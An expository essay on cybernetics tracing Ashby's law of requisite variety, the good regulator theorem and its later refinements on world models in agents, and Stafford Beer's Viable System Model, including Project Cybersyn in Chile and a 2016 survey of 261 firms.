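The system can make up the difference through amplification, increasing its responses from eight to 32, provided that it can also tell more disturbances apart. Or it can use attenuation, keeping away three-quarters of the disturbances and leaving 16, as a mouse does by staying in its hole when owls are out. The management theorist Stafford Beer later applied both methods to organisations. Two bits of buffering would also be enough. In a buffered environment, each response would give the same outcome for up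 to four disturbances, as a thicker wall might make possible.

The limits themselves may be adjustable. If eight outcomes were acceptable instead of two, the original eight responses could be enough. Ashby called lowering standards a "somewhat trivial" solution, but one that shouldn't be forgotten, and people often settle for it. His example is an ecologist who can't control every aspect of an infection and so concentrates on new outbreaks and leaves the spread of existing ones alone. An animal has less choice because it can't accept a body temperature of 50 °C. If none of the remedies is available, the organism dies, which Ashby noted is extremely common.

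### Finding out that the disturbances are fewer than they look

The remaining remedy is for the regulator, or its designer, to discover a constraint on the disturbances, like the one that limits traffic lights to four of eight possible signals. Suppose the 64 disturbances are combinations of six yes-or-no events, and three of those events always happen together. Those three count as one, which leaves four events and only 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The environment and the responses have not changed, but the 2-bit shortfall disappears because it came from overestimating the variety of the disturbances.

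Chapter 13 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* applies this idea to very large systems such as economies, ecosystems and sick brains. Ashby argued that they are hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, not because of size in itself. That variety tends to grow with size because each extra part may start in an unknown state or let in something from outside. When the regulator's capacity is fixed and the other remedies are unavailable, "the discovery of a constraint is the would-be regulator's only hope". He compared the law to the statistician Ronald Fisher's proof that a set of data contains a limited amount of information. Once people know the maximum, they can try to get close to it instead of hoping that someone cleverer will exceed it.

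The constraint that interested Ashby most was repetition. Suppose three kinds of disturbance can affect a water bath: a draught, a patch of sunshine and a cold flask. If 400 disturbances occur over a year, they can come in 3⁴⁰⁰ possible orders, or about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰. No one could build a bath that needed a separately designed response to each order. But every disturbance is one of the same three kinds, so three responses, used repeatedly, can match any order.

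A supernova is unlikely to appear twice in an observatory director's career, so a director who wants to photograph one can't rely on repeated attempts. The director has to draw up a table beforehand, with rows for the part of the sky, the time of day and the kind of light, and make sure there is a suitable plate and filter for each.

Relying on a constraint is risky because it may stop holding. If the three events that always happened together begin to happen separately, a regulator with eight responses is 2 bits short again. Its past record would not show this weakness, because the regulator coped perfectly well while the constraint held.

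### Three common misreadings

*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1968 paper on the law, says that many later references to it have little to do with what he wrote or distort it altogether.

The law applies only to disturbances that would affect the essential variables, and buffering and a wide acceptable set both reduce the number of responses a regulator needs. A heater with two settings can keep a house warm through countless kinds of weather, because most differences between them don't matter to the indoor temperature. People often misread the law as requiring a regulator to be at least as complex as its whole environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* comes close to this reading when it requires the regulator's variety to equal or exceed that of the system it regulates.

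The main article on the law at Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the stronger version because that version leaves out buffering. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Buffering may be only part of the explanation, because the bacterium repeats its choice many times, and 20 choices between two actions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. It also doesn't need to reach any particular spot, since many places have enough food and no poison.

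A related claim is that even modest processes of gaining knowledge would need more computing power than the whole planet could supply. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2019) disputes this. It still advises people to approach such processes without assuming that they are in control, but for ethical reasons that don't depend on estimates of computing power.

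The law also does not imply that more variety is always better. Principia Cybernetica Web advises always trying to maximise internal variety because the possible disturbances are unlimited. This makes some sense, since a spare response may suit a disturbance that nobody foresaw. But if the disturbances are unlimited, no finite stock of responses can match them all, and the advice gives no guidance on which responses to add or when to stop. In the first game, a fourth column would not help R, who already wins every round. The system also has to build and maintain any extra responses, and choosing among 32 equally likely responses takes 5 bits of information each time, while choosing among eight takes 3.

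Enough variety also does not guarantee success. In Ashby's five-row table, R has four moves and still can't produce a c. The player who rolls a die has enough moves too, and lacks only a rule that connects them to the rows. An untrained person at the controls of an aeroplane has the same range of responses as the pilot but doesn't know which to use.

### Is the law only a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called Ashby's idea "a limited tautology" and denied that it was a general law. Dewhurst argued that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may lead designers to overlook other ways of building an effective controller. The second point is a good objection to the version without buffering, because an engineer who believes that every disturbance needs its own response may add sensors and motors to a bath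 that only needs insulation.

Ashby had already accepted most of the first point. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It describes which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible, so no new machine or material could overthrow it, just as no experiment could find three objects that form the corners of a square. He also admitted that the law is trite in simple cases. A press photographer with 20 subjects that differ in brightness and distance obviously needs a camera with at least 20 settings to get uniform negatives. He thought the law became useful in cases too complicated for intuition, where someone has to count.

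Everything that goes into the count has to come from observation: which disturbances occur, which of them the regulator can tell apart, what outcome follows from each combination of disturbance and response, and which outcomes the system can survive. The law only connects these facts, so a mistake about any of them carries over into the conclusion.

Another of Ashby's exercises shows how easily this can happen. A ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, which comes to about 0.63 bits a second, and the wheel can take one of 50 positions every second, which adds 5.64. Since these controls are normally sufficient, Ashby concluded that gusts, traffic and shoals don't usually produce more than about 6.3 bits a second. This assumes that K and V(O) are zero. But a heavy hull absorbs many small gusts, and a ship in open water can drift some way off course without harm, so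 the disturbances could produce a good deal more.

This freedom in counting makes it easy to protect the law from apparent counterexamples. If a regulator copes with fewer responses than the law seems to require, someone can always say afterwards that there was more buffering than they had thought, or that the disturbances were less varied. Ashby recommended redrawing the boundary between D and T when an environment turned out to be noisy, so that the noise counted as part of the disturbance. He added that this doesn't remove the noise, and that the regulator then needs a more complex response. Anyone using the law to predict that a particular regulator will fail therefore has to specify the disturbances, responses, buffering and acceptable set before seeing how the regulator performs.

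## Whether a good regulator must contain a model (1970–2025)

The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of responses a regulator needs, but the regulator also has to pick the right one each time. Ashby took up this problem with Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois. Until then, people who designed regulators for air traffic or the economy had treated making a model as one method among many. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that a model was necessary. If they were right, a designer could start on a model knowing the effort wouldn't be wasted, and brain researchers would know that a brain has to model its environment.

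### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a state of the system, S, a response by the regulator, R, and an outcome, Z. S takes the place of the disturbance in Ashby's table games, and a fixed table ψ gives the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). Each state occurs with a constant probability. A regulator is then a list of probabilities p(R|S), the chance of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), any lower. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulators follow a rule

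R = h(S),

where h assigns exactly one response to each state.

Take a room whose temperature in °C depends on the weather and on what the regulator does:

| | Heater | Nothing | Blinds | Boiler at full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 20 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Cloud | 25 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Sun | 30 | 25 | 20 | 35 |

Suppose frost, cloud and sunshine each occur a third of the time. A regulator turns on the heater in frost and does nothing under cloud, but in sunshine it either does nothing or lowers the blinds, with equal probability. The room is then at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 25 °C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always lowers the blinds in sunshine, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

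The proof turns this improvement into a general argument. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and two of them lead to different outcomes. Let p and q be the overall probabilities of these outcomes, with p at least as large as q. Now shift a small probability Δ from the response that leads to the rarer outcome to the one that leads to the commoner outcome. The probabilities become p + Δ and q − Δ, and the entropy changes at the rate

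dH/dΔ = log₂((q − Δ)/(p + Δ)).

This is negative, because q − Δ is smaller than p + Δ. The entropy has fallen, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state.

The regulator may still vary its responses when they lead to the same outcome. When it is cloudy, for example, it could toss a coin to choose between doing nothing and lowering the blinds, because the room is at 20 °C either way. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Dropping the coin toss doesn't change the entropy, and it leaves one response for each state. This mapping from states to responses is the rule h.

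Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The heating table is a counterexample, since running the boiler at full power gives a constant 35 °C. But *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the proof doesn't need the assumption.

### What "model" means in the proof

The regulator is a model only in the sense that its response is a function, h, of the system's state. People usually expect a model to do more, such as predict what the system will do next. Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which suggests a one-to-one match, but h can assign the same response to several states. For example, a regulator that lowers the blinds in both cloud and sunshine is optimal, although its response doesn't show whether the sky is cloudy or sunny.

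A regulator that runs the boiler at full power in all weathers is optimal too, even though the room is then at 35 °C, because the theorem drops Ashby's earlier condition that the outcome must also be acceptable. The regulator's response carries no information about the weather, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) concludes that a regulator with one constant response is not a model in any sensible meaning of the word.

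Minimising entropy can even drive a system out of its acceptable set. Suppose a regulator has no control over a room's temperature on 80% of days, with the room at 20 °C on 50% of days and at 30 °C on 30%. On the remaining 20%, it can choose either temperature. Always choosing 20 °C gives the temperature an entropy of about 0.88 bits, and always choosing 30 °C gives 1 bit. If the climate warms and those figures of 50% and 30% become 30% and 50%, a regulator that minimises entropy will choose 30 °C, even if the people in the room can only tolerate 20 °C.

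The theorem also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the full state, so it never has to infer anything from partial evidence. It needs no memory, because each round is independent. The theorem covers only which response goes with which state, so it doesn't show that the regulator contains any representation of the weather. Three switches wired to three weather sensors would be enough. The researcher John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a device that just copied the state to its output would count as a model. He calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

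The "every" in the title is wrong as well, because the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result "correct but trivial". The slogan has nevertheless lasted. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby with the view that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system.

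Conant and Ashby did consider a changing environment. They wrote that if the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the rule h will change appropriately, and the regulator will need a time-varying model. *A Straightforward Explanation* claims that these probabilities have no effect on the optimal regulator. That is true of the heating table, where one rule gives 20 °C however often it freezes, but not in general, as the example of the warming climate shows. Neither account explains how a regulator would get from the old rule to the new one. If the heater wears out and the table itself changes, the theorem describes the best regulator for the new table, but the old regulator would need something like the homeostat's slow loop to turn into that one.

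### A controller that runs in step with the disturbance

In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published a related result in control theory, the mathematics behind automatic controllers. Their internal model principle does involve time and feedback.

Suppose a machine repeatedly warms a water bath by one degree, leaves it alone, then cools it by one degree. To hold the temperature constant, a controller has to cool, do nothing and warm in step with the machine. Once it succeeds, the thermometer reading stays constant and doesn't indicate what the machine will do next. The controller must therefore produce the sequence itself, so something inside it must go through the same three-step cycle.

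Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out the assumptions of a general version that Hepburn and Wonham developed:

1. The environment runs by itself, and neither the controller nor the thing it controls (the "plant", here the bath) affects it.
2. From any starting point, the plant eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
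3. From then on, the controller runs without using any information from the plant.
4. From then on, the state of the environment fixes the states of the plant and the controller.

There is therefore a mapping ν from environment states to controller states that stays correct as both change. If ν(e) = c, and the environment goes from e to e′ while the controller goes from c to c′, then ν(e′) = c′. This is a stronger sense of "model" than in the 1970 theorem, because the controller's changes of state must correspond to the environment's. The mapping can still send several environment states to the same controller state, so a controller that settles into a single state satisfies the condition trivially.

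The third assumption fails for many ordinary controllers. If random draughts disturb the bath and the target is a range of temperatures, the controller has to keep reacting to the thermometer to hold the bath within that range. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can show only that the controller models the combined system of environment, plant and controller.

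The internal cycle suits the disturbance the designer expected. If the machine beside the bath switches to a four-step cycle, the controller falls out of step and the temperature varies again. Engineers can sometimes prepare for this with an internal model that adjusts itself. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives conditions under which they can build such controllers for nonlinear systems. One condition is that the plant's hidden internal motion remains stable while its output is on target.

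### Memory for a task that is not yet known

Wentworth's repair drops the assumption that the regulator observes the state directly. The regulator gets data, X, which may leave the state uncertain, and it maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) instead of minimising entropy. Its best response depends only on P(S|X), the probability of each state given the data. If two sets of data give the same probabilities, a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both the same way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for entropy. Both results concern only the regulator's behaviour. It acts as if it had first estimated the state, but it may contain no estimate.

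Wentworth adds a memory to show when a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information X, stores something about it as M, and later receives more information, Y, which determines the task. It must then respond using only M and Y. For example, a nurse examines a patient by day (X) and leaves a note (M) for a colleague on the night shift, who later receives a call (Y).

Suppose the day's tests show whether the patient has an infection and whether they are bleeding internally. If the night calls only concern infections, one bit in the note is enough. If they can concern either problem, the note must include both answers, and it then contains everything the tests revealed about the patient's condition.

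Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that makes optimal decisions with the smallest possible memory. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for the state, the best responses are the same for every task, so distinguishing them would waste memory. If they give different probabilities and the range of tasks is rich enough, the best responses differ for at least one task, so the memory has to distinguish them. M therefore distinguishes exactly those sets of data that give different probabilities, which means it stores P(S|X) in some code.

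A memory of this kind prepares a system to switch tasks, provided the new task was on the original list. Because the memory must be as small as possible, it leaves out whatever the listed tasks don't need. If the night nurse has to give a drug that nobody planned for, the note may not mention the patient's allergies. The note also describes the patient as they were in the evening, and Wentworth's proof has no step in which the regulator updates M if the patient's condition changes overnight.

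### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Researchers in artificial life, who study simple simulated creatures and robots, have many examples of agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconciles these examples with the claim that a good regulator must contain a model by changing what it means to have one. Under its definition, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs.

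In a simple example, a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches on when it reads 19 °C, switches off when it reads 21 °C and otherwise stays as it is. The acceptable range is 19 to 21 °C. If the thermostat starts on at 19 °C, it and the room cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

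An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs also change as they should. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 °C and turned on the heat would expect 20 or 21 °C next. If the thermometer then showed 21 °C, they would conclude that the room was at 21 °C. The thermostat switches off at that reading, and the belief assigned to "off" includes 21 °C. That belief is less precise than the reading would justify, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information.

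In the general case, an agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable pairs of agent and environment states in which every pair leads to a pair in the set. The belief for an agent state x consists of all the environment states paired with x in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if beliefs defined this way update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met. The proof covers regulators of any complexity and doesn't require the agent to have full access to its environment, but it assumes that both are deterministic and change in discrete steps.

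This generality means that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can ascribe to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. That belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model. They also stress that the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set of combinations to use.

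If someone opens a window and the room cools by a degree per step even with the heater on, no set of combinations keeps the temperature between 19 and 21 °C. The thermostat is then no longer a good regulator, so the theorem can't be used to ascribe beliefs to it. An observer who kept the old interpretation would say it had a false belief, because it was on and "expected" 20 or 21 °C but read something lower. None of the thermostat's states corresponds to that surprise. The observer could instead include the open window among the environment's possible states from the start, but the thermostat would then have to cope with it to count as a good regulator.

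### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give conditions under which the model can't be trivial. By "world model" they mean a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The term has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people also use it for learned simulators and systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any fixed rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action.

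They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

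To find P for a particular action, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve returning to the same state and trying the action there, say, ten times. The agent can aim for the result to occur at most r times, or more than r times. If P is 0.3, "more than r" is the better choice when r is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most r" is better from 3 upwards. A good agent therefore switches goals at r = 3, which shows that P is about 3/10, or 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

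For imperfect agents the switch is less sharp, and the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this comes to 1/√(n − 1). An agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent must therefore contain an estimate accurate to within 0.1 if it can handle goals of 101 steps, and to within 0.01 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps.

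Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no world model. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely each result is. The heating regulator in the 1970 theorem is such an agent, because it deals with each day separately.

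The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything or that act partly at random. The result is still weak for rare events. When n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, so an agent could treat even a lethal event as impossible and still meet the standard.

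The assumption that the probabilities never change also means that the agent is general only in the goals it can pursue. Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a boiler's temperature and pressure always rise together. An agent can plan well by predicting both, without knowing which drives the other. If an engineer then fits a valve that holds the pressure down, the agent needs to know whether the temperature will fall too, and it can't tell from its old predictions. An agent that can't learn how its surroundings work beforehand has to keep learning while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as its surroundings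 respond.

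## Stafford Beer's Viable System Model and its tests (1971–2016)

Stafford Beer, who became production controller of a steelworks at 23, turned Ashby's law into a design for organisations. The design centres on the competition between optimising internal operations and adapting to the environment. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) traces it to an army unit of 180 illiterate young soldiers that Beer ran in 1947 and 1948. The unit struck every visitor as an organic whole, and Beer began to look for patterns that hold for both individuals and groups. Few people studied his first version, which used set theory, so in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he described the model in terms of the human nervous system.

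The model has five functions, numbered System 1 to System 5. Beer claimed that they are necessary and sufficient for viability, meaning that an organism or organisation must have all five to maintain a separate existence, and needs no others if all five work together.

### Five functions in one bakery

Suppose the baker beside the railway station has expanded. Her company now runs the station shop, a café in the town centre and a wholesale business that supplies hotels, and all three share the same ovens.

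System 1 consists of the units that do what the company exists to do, here the shop, the café and the round. Each has its own manager, customers and problems. Beer wanted such managers to have a good deal of freedom, because the owner can't have a response ready for everything that might go wrong in three different trades. The accounts office is not part of System 1, because the company doesn't exist to keep accounts.

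Free units get in one another's way. The round needs the ovens at four in the morning for the hotels' breakfasts, and the shop needs them at the same time for the first train. After a bad week, each manager books more oven time than the unit needs, which makes the other do the same. System 2 damps this kind of oscillation, and in the bakery it is an oven timetable. In *The Viable System Model*, a recorded teaching session that shares its title with his paper, Beer describes a steelmaking department that wants ten tonnes an hour, all the time, while the department that supplies it plans to deliver it all on Friday afternoon. His best example is a school timetable. He had never met a teacher who felt victimised by one, and he concluded that System 2 works when people experience it as a service instead of a command.

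System 3 is the first part of the bakery with a view of the whole business. It divides the flour, staff and money among the units and agrees targets with their managers. This wider view can lead to decisions that no unit would reach alone. In Beer's extreme case, head office closes a profitable unit because the money would earn more elsewhere. System 3 also has an auditing channel, System 3*, for checking the managers' reports against what is actually happening. For example, the owner might inspect the café's storeroom herself. Beer called Systems 1 to 3, which handle the company's internal optimisation, the "inside and now".

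System 4 deals with the "outside and then". It adapts the organization to its environment through market research, product development and corporate planning. In the bakery, someone reads the council's planning notices, tries out a new loaf and works out how a two-year closure of the station would affect the company's cash.

System 5 sets policy and decides what kind of organisation it is part of, such as whether a company that sells frozen dough to supermarkets should still call itself a bakery. Beer thought System 5 was very difficult to identify in practice, because shareholders, staff and customers give different answers when asked what business the company is in.

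The five systems are functions, and one person can perform several of them. The baker may act as System 3 when she sets the shifts and as System 4 when she visits the council. Beer drew System 5 at the top of his diagrams, but he said he had never meant them as a hierarchy.

### Matching variety, and what to do when a summary hides trouble

Beer drew the organisation as a set of loops, which he called homeostats after Ashby's machine. In each loop two sides keep adjusting to each other, and one side usually has far more variety. The café's customers can want more things than the staff can provide, and the staff do more in a day than the owner can follow. The system therefore attenuates variety on its way to management and amplifies it on its way back. A menu and a weekly sales summary are attenuators. Beer's favourite amplifier was the rule of the road, since one instruction to keep left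 regulates millions of journeys. When a student asked why that wasn't an attenuator, he replied that most such devices are both, depending on which side you look from.

Beer applied the law of requisite variety to the two sides of a loop, to the channel between them, and to the point where a message crosses a boundary and someone has to translate it. For example, if a hotel cook tells the driver that the rolls go stale by noon, but the driver's form only has a box for "quality poor", the bakehouse doesn't learn what to change.

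Ashby did not accept that the law applied to the two sides as well as to the channels. Beer answered with an example from psychiatry, Ashby's own field. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so a finer diagnosis doesn't help if it leads to the same treatment. Beer seems to be right, because in Ashby's game with nine rows and three columns, R sees every row perfectly and still can't reduce the number of outcomes below three.

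A summary can also leave out an important detail. Beer's remedy was an alarm that bypasses ordinary reporting. He called it algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Suppose the station shop could sell 1,000 loaves a day with its present staff and ovens, and normally sells about 900, a ratio of 0.9. One week the ratio falls to 0.6. The shop's manager is alerted first and has, say, two days to fix the problem. If the ratio hasn't recovered by then, the alarm goes directly to the owner, who would otherwise have seen only a slight dip in the month's total. An unusually good figure can also set off a signal, because whatever caused it may be worth copying.

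Beer's alarm calls in people who can think about the cause, whereas the similar alarm in Ashby's homeostat, a relay, only moved a switch to its next position. Somebody still has to choose the threshold and the delay. If the threshold is too sensitive, the owner spends her day on false alarms, and if the delay is too long, she loses the commuters to another baker before the alarm reaches her.

The model also repeats at every level, a property Beer called recursion. In his words, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". The station shop has its own tills and counters, its own rota, and a manager who looks ahead to the summer. The company belongs to a trade and a town. The same five functions serve as a checklist at each level.

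The forward plans of the units do not add up to a plan for the whole. Beer's example is an insurance group with companies in Canada, the United States, England and Hong Kong. The Canadian manager might consider an office in Saskatchewan, but no local manager has reason to consider Borneo, so nobody will consider it unless the group has a System 4 of its own.

Recursion does not settle how far a higher level may interfere with a lower one. Beer compared the relationship to breathing, which needs no thought until someone has to run for a bus. He taught that management should restrict a unit's variety only as far as the identity of the whole requires. On this view, the owner may forbid the café to sell a rival bakery's bread, but she should not choose its chairs.

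### The balance between System 3 and System 4

The people in these two functions have to keep each other informed. Those in System 3 know how full the ovens are, what each loaf costs and how long it takes to train someone for a new product. Without this knowledge, a planner will propose a delivery round that the company can't bake enough bread for. The people in System 4 know what may change and what the company could do about it. A production manager who hasn't heard about the station closure may sign a ten-year lease on an oven to bake croissants for commuters.

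According to Beer's second axiom of management, the variety of System 3 equals the variety of System 4. Ashby's law suggests why they should at least be comparable. Suppose System 4 can distinguish eight possible futures (3 bits), each calling for a different arrangement of the business, but System 3 can run the company in only two ways (1 bit). Without buffering, at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes remain. If only one of them is acceptable, most of the foresight is wasted. If instead System 3 can run the company in eight ways but System 4 can distinguish only two futures, a fixed rule for responding to them can use at most two of the eight arrangements. The company pays to maintain the other six without knowing when to use them.

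Ashby's law sets a minimum, though, and doesn't require the two varieties to be equal. Beer also held that the varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal on their own, and that good design makes this happen with the least harm to people and the least cost. If the bakery has no response to the closure, for example, it may end up matching its smaller market by dismissing half its staff. Read this way, the axiom describes where a system ends up, so a manager can't use it to tell whether the system is in trouble now. Beer told his students that they could recognise a shortage of variety without counting states, as when three men without computers have to plan production for a whole steelworks.

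Comparable variety doesn't mean equal budgets. One afternoon a week may be enough for System 4 in a small bakery, whereas a drug company may need thousands of researchers.

Suppose the company has £40,000 to spend. The production manager wants an oven that will cut the cost of every loaf, and the planner wants a delivery round that would survive a closure of the station. They first try to agree between themselves, perhaps on a second-hand oven and a trial round two days a week. Under Beer's third axiom, System 5, here the owner, needs only as much variety as they leave unresolved. If they began with 16 possible plans and agree to drop all but two, she has one bit of choice left. She chooses by deciding what the company is for. If it is a bakery for the town, she can accept more expensive loaves in exchange for the round. If it exists to serve commuters, she may prefer the oven and accept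 that the company will probably close when the station does.

Beer thought System 5 should spend much more effort watching over this balance than giving orders. The balance covered investments of time, care, attention and talent as well as money. He offered no formula for the right split, a problem James March later treated as a choice between exploration and exploitation.

When System 3 dominates, the result is what Beer called the buggy-whip syndrome. A firm that makes whips for horse-drawn carriages improves its machinery and leather and cuts its costs. It still loses money, and nobody there understands why, because they haven't noticed that people are buying cars.

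Without an effective System 4, System 5 tends to collapse into System 3. Beer explained that directors have usually been promoted from running operations and feel uncomfortable with no clear duties beyond being wise and pleasant. When something goes wrong in production, they take up a problem they understand and never return to their own role. He compared such an organisation to a cat that lacks its higher brain and so can kick when someone prods it but can't plan.

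When System 4 dominates, the danger is "flights of imagination", a phrase Beer quotes from a journal article. The bakery might open trial shops in three towns while its ovens break down and its best baker leaves. Beer says much less about this failure than about the other, but his remedy for both failures is to bring the people in Systems 3, 4 and 5 together in a room built for making decisions.

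Liverpool John Moores University's *Falcondale Collection*, a catalogue of Beer's filmed lectures, records his claim that every major business failure he had come across depended deeply on a failure of this balance. The claim draws on a consultant's experience of firms that failed, so we can't tell from it how many firms with the same imbalance survived. Also, once a firm has collapsed, it is easy to find something outside it that its managers should have noticed.

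### Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

Beer's largest trial of the model was in Chile, where the Socialist president Salvador Allende was bringing much of industry under state ownership. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, was never completed. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), Beer received a letter in July 1971 from Fernando Flores, a young engineer in Allende's government who believed he could apply Beer's ideas on a national scale. Beer went to Chile that November and spent ten days working out a plan with a small local team before presenting it to Allende.

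Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) describes the core of the project as a set of models of the nationalised factories and a network for sending economic data quickly. Chile had few computers, so the network consisted of telex machines, which send typed messages over lines similar to telephone lines. Factories sent Santiago figures such as output, raw material stocks and attendance, and staff there fed them into a mainframe.

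A program called Cyberstride then filtered the figures. It compared each new value with a forecast based on earlier ones and weighed four explanations: ordinary variation, a single freak value, a lasting shift to a new level, or a change of trend. Suppose attendance at a factory is normally about 95% and drops to 80% one day, perhaps because of a local holiday. If it is 80% again the next day, a freak value becomes less likely and a lasting shift more likely. The program was an attenuator, meant to reduce a mass of daily numbers to the few changes that needed attention. Under the plan, Beer's alarms would go to the factory first, and to officials above it only if the problem persisted.

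The project's simulator, CHECO, was a computer model of the Chilean economy that let planners test policies before adopting them, as System 4 should, but it remained experimental. The operations room, where Systems 3, 4 and 5 were meant to meet, was hexagonal and had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests for changing the wall displays. The team finished a prototype around the end of 1972, but designers had to prepare many of the displays by hand.

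In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving. The government used the telex network to find out what was running short, which roads were open and where it still had trucks, and then to redirect those trucks. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. In the model's terms, it gave the government a channel with enough capacity to match a fast-changing disturbance.

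The strike was a real test, mostly of the telex machines. The operations room was not ready, the simulator played no part, and people wrote and read the messages that mattered. Any fast network would have helped, even one designed without System 4 in mind. The network was also not the only reason the government survived, since Allende brought military officers into his cabinet to end the strike.

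By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms took part in the system to some degree. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Medina notes that the coup also ended the experiment in cybernetic management. The trial showed that a country with few computers could collect factory data quickly. But it lasted less than two years, in an economy in crisis, with no comparable group of factories outside the system, so it can't show whether the five functions would have kept Chilean industry viable. The coup doesn't refute the model either, because the project's builders had designed the system to regulate production and hadn't given it any way to respond to an army.

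### A survey of 261 firms

Beer's other evidence came mainly from consultancy. Walker (2020), in *The VSM Guide*, a handbook for applying the model, reports that Beer had demonstrated efficiency gains of 30 to 60%. Walker had hoped to visit a small business and ask what the model had done for it, but couldn't find a suitable one. Most applications were in very large companies, and most were outside the UK.

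In *A Test of the Viable System Model*, Schwaninger and Scheef (2016) tested the theory on a larger sample. They handed out a questionnaire at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, mostly to senior managers and company owners. They received 349 complete replies and considered 261 usable. Forty questions measured the five functions. They asked, for example, whether head office agrees binding goals with the units (System 3) and whether the firm changes its strategy after checking external trends (System 4).

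They couldn't measure viability directly, so they used the firm's culture as a stand-in. Respondents rated their own firm between 11 pairs of opposites on a five-point scale, such as open or closed, adaptive or unadaptive, modest or arrogant. These are the coefficients for each function, with the others and the firm's age and size held constant:

| Function | All firms (261) | 50 or more staff (181) | Fewer than 50 staff (80) |
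|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| System 3 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

Schwaninger and Scheef call the coefficients standardised. Judging by the constants in the same regressions, each one is probably the change in the culture score, in points, when a function's score rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the firms differ). The culture score's standard deviation is 0.74 points, so the effects for Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 across all firms are modest, at about a sixth to a third of that. The variables in the regression together account for 48.5% of the variation in culture.

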